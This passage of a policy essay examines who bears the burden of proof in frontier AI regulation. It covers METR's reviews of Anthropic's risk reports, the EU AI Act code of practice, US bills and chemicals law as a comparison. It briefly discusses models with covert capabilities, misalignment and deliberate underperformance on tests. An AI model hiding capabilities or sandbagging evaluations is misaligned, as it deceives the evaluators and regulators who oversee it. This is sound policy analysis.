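A high score can justify asking for better evidence, such as a test with active defenders or a trial with real novices in a laboratory. It can also justify temporary safeguards if the burden they impose is small compared with the possible harm. But the score itself doesn't prove harm, and an official who names an attacker still needs evidence that the capability would lead to harm in practice.

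### Evidence first, or rules that produce evidence?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks, which they consider limited so far. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as the internet. A hacking score of 40 doesn't measure marginal risk. An official would need to know how much further criminals get with the model than with the tools they already use.

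Bommasani and colleagues also want developers to be more transparent, and they propose working out in advance which policy should follow from which kind of evidence, so they are not arguing for doing nothing until harm occurs.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answered the wider call for "evidence-based" rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but warn that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s demanded more evidence to delay regulation. They therefore want AI regulation to aim first at producing evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

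Both groups want developers to disclose more, but they differ over how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on duties to test and disclose. If a government must show a risk before it can order the test that would reveal the risk, it may never be able to order the test.

The history of tobacco and fossil fuels is weaker support for holding models back. Both were dangerous, so delay in acting against them looks foolish in hindsight. A fair count would include false alarms, where waiting for evidence was the right decision.

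Requiring proof of added risk first is difficult in practice because the evidence can be confidential. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but an official who had to prove the risk from the published version would lack most of the best evidence, whether it supported or weakened the case.

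### When evaluators accept the conclusion and reject the proof

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. Part of the report deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The first in that part's chain of claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The models' failure on capability tests can't establish that on its own, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes.

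In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

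The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part, but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication.

If a regulator had to decide on the basis of that review, the outcome would depend entirely on which side had the burden of proof. Anthropic would lose if it had to rule out serious misalignment with confidence, and the government would lose if it had to show that the risk was high.

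The reviewers are reassured mainly by the limits of what current models can do. This reason is likely to stop holding before their others, since each new model can do more. An argument based on tested safeguards might hold longer.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low because more evidence had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

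The absence of reported successes can be decent evidence that a model lacks a capability if many people have had months to use it and a success would have been hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence if one small team had a week. In a small example from METR's May review, Anthropic's summary of a survey about how people used the model wrongly counted one missing answer as a negative one.

In a third review, the conclusion depended on how much proof was required. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible. An early warning should come when a danger is plausible, before it is proven.

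### What the rules require

Governments have mostly moved towards rules that require developers to produce evidence. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models, while the emerging consensus centres on safety frameworks that developers write, publish and carry out. Under a licensing system, a developer has to persuade a regulator before it can release a model, but it can meet a duty to publish a framework without persuading anyone.

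#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act shifts the burden of proof to providers based on training compute rather than a test score. The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". Apollo Research pointed out in 2024 that nobody had yet specified these capabilities, so evaluators had to guess which tests would identify them. But the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate that argument.

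The code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Besides matching the elicitation skills of realistic attackers, signatories agree to:

- use elicitation that is at least state of the art;
- reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose;
- test the model in a set-up that matches how people are expected to use it;
- allow for under-elicitation in the safety margin they apply when they judge whether a risk is acceptable.

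Providers also agree to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. They report that judgement to the Commission's AI Office but don't have to wait for approval. If the Commission wants to impose further safeguards because of a systemic risk, the burden of proof shifts to the Commission, whose own evaluation must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

The code dates from July 2025. Meta declined to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

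#### The United States

Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the developer would have to persuade the government first. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called in September for a law requiring every AI company to accept independent monitors inside the company.

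Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, comes close to the reverse. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" matters for lower bounds because a projection that the score would rise from 30% to 42% with eight times the budget, even if sound, would hardly persuade a judge that a catastrophe is close.

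*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the dispute that followed. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's overall record but agreed that it could have handled the draft better. Mowshowitz considers the draft stronger than the rival FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on overriding state laws, which is separate from the standard of proof in court.

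Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. These are mostly duties to produce evidence. Transformer reports that a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a developer can't easily know in advance what it would have to show.

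Another proposal would have the government collect evidence itself. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors.

A deadline can decide the outcome even when the rules don't mention a burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Careful elicitation takes time, so a short deadline would also favour tests that understate the model's capabilities.

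The four schemes below would treat the same caveat very differently.

| Rule or proposal | Who has to persuade whom | If the evidence is inconclusive | Effect of adding "this score is a lower bound" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The provider has to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable | The provider holds the model back | The provider needs a wider safety margin |
| MONITOR Act | The developer has to persuade the government | The model stays unreleased | The developer needs more evidence |
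| CAISI evaluation with a deadline | Nobody has to persuade anyone | The developer can release the model | None on the release itself |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government has to persuade a court | The developer can release the model | Little, since a possible later gain is not an imminent risk |

Company policies can also shift the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. Calvin objects to the version that replaced it, which he says abandons the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Test scores were lower bounds both before and after the change, so the lower-bound framing can't have moved the burden.

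Disputes over these rules will probably get harder as more money depends on them. Apollo Research expects that developers facing costly delays will have an incentive to challenge the tests, in extreme cases in court. A company's lawyers could easily attack a loose claim of "at least 30%" if, for example, the testers never searched the transcripts for copied answers.

### How chemicals law divides the burden

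Chemical regulators have faced the same problem for decades, since nobody can prove that a substance is harmless in every use. The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, follows the rule "no data, no market". A company generally has to register a substance with safety data before making or importing one tonne or more of it a year, and larger quantities require more data.

Registration isn't approval. The European Chemicals Agency checks that every file is complete but examines the quality of only some. Companies do need permission for certain highly hazardous substances. To get it, they have to show that they control the risk adequately or, failing that, that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. But if the authorities want to restrict some other substance, they have to show that its risk is unacceptable, so part of the burden stays with the government even under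 a law known for putting it on industry.

The original US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put much of the burden of proof on the regulator. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without new tests. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) but didn't have to test it first, and could normally start production after 90 days if the agency took no action. To order tests, the EPA first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large amounts of it would reach people or the environment. The agency therefore often needed data before it could require data, a problem that Casper and colleagues want AI regulation to avoid.

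Restricting a chemical was even harder. The EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option.

A chemical is as toxic in ten years as it is today, so its safety data stay useful, but an AI version of "no data, no market" would have to require new tests over time. The 90-day rule is a closer comparison, because an AI evaluator running out of time has the same effect as the EPA doing nothing. Congress changed that default in 2016, and the EPA now has to make a finding about each new chemical before a company can start producing it.
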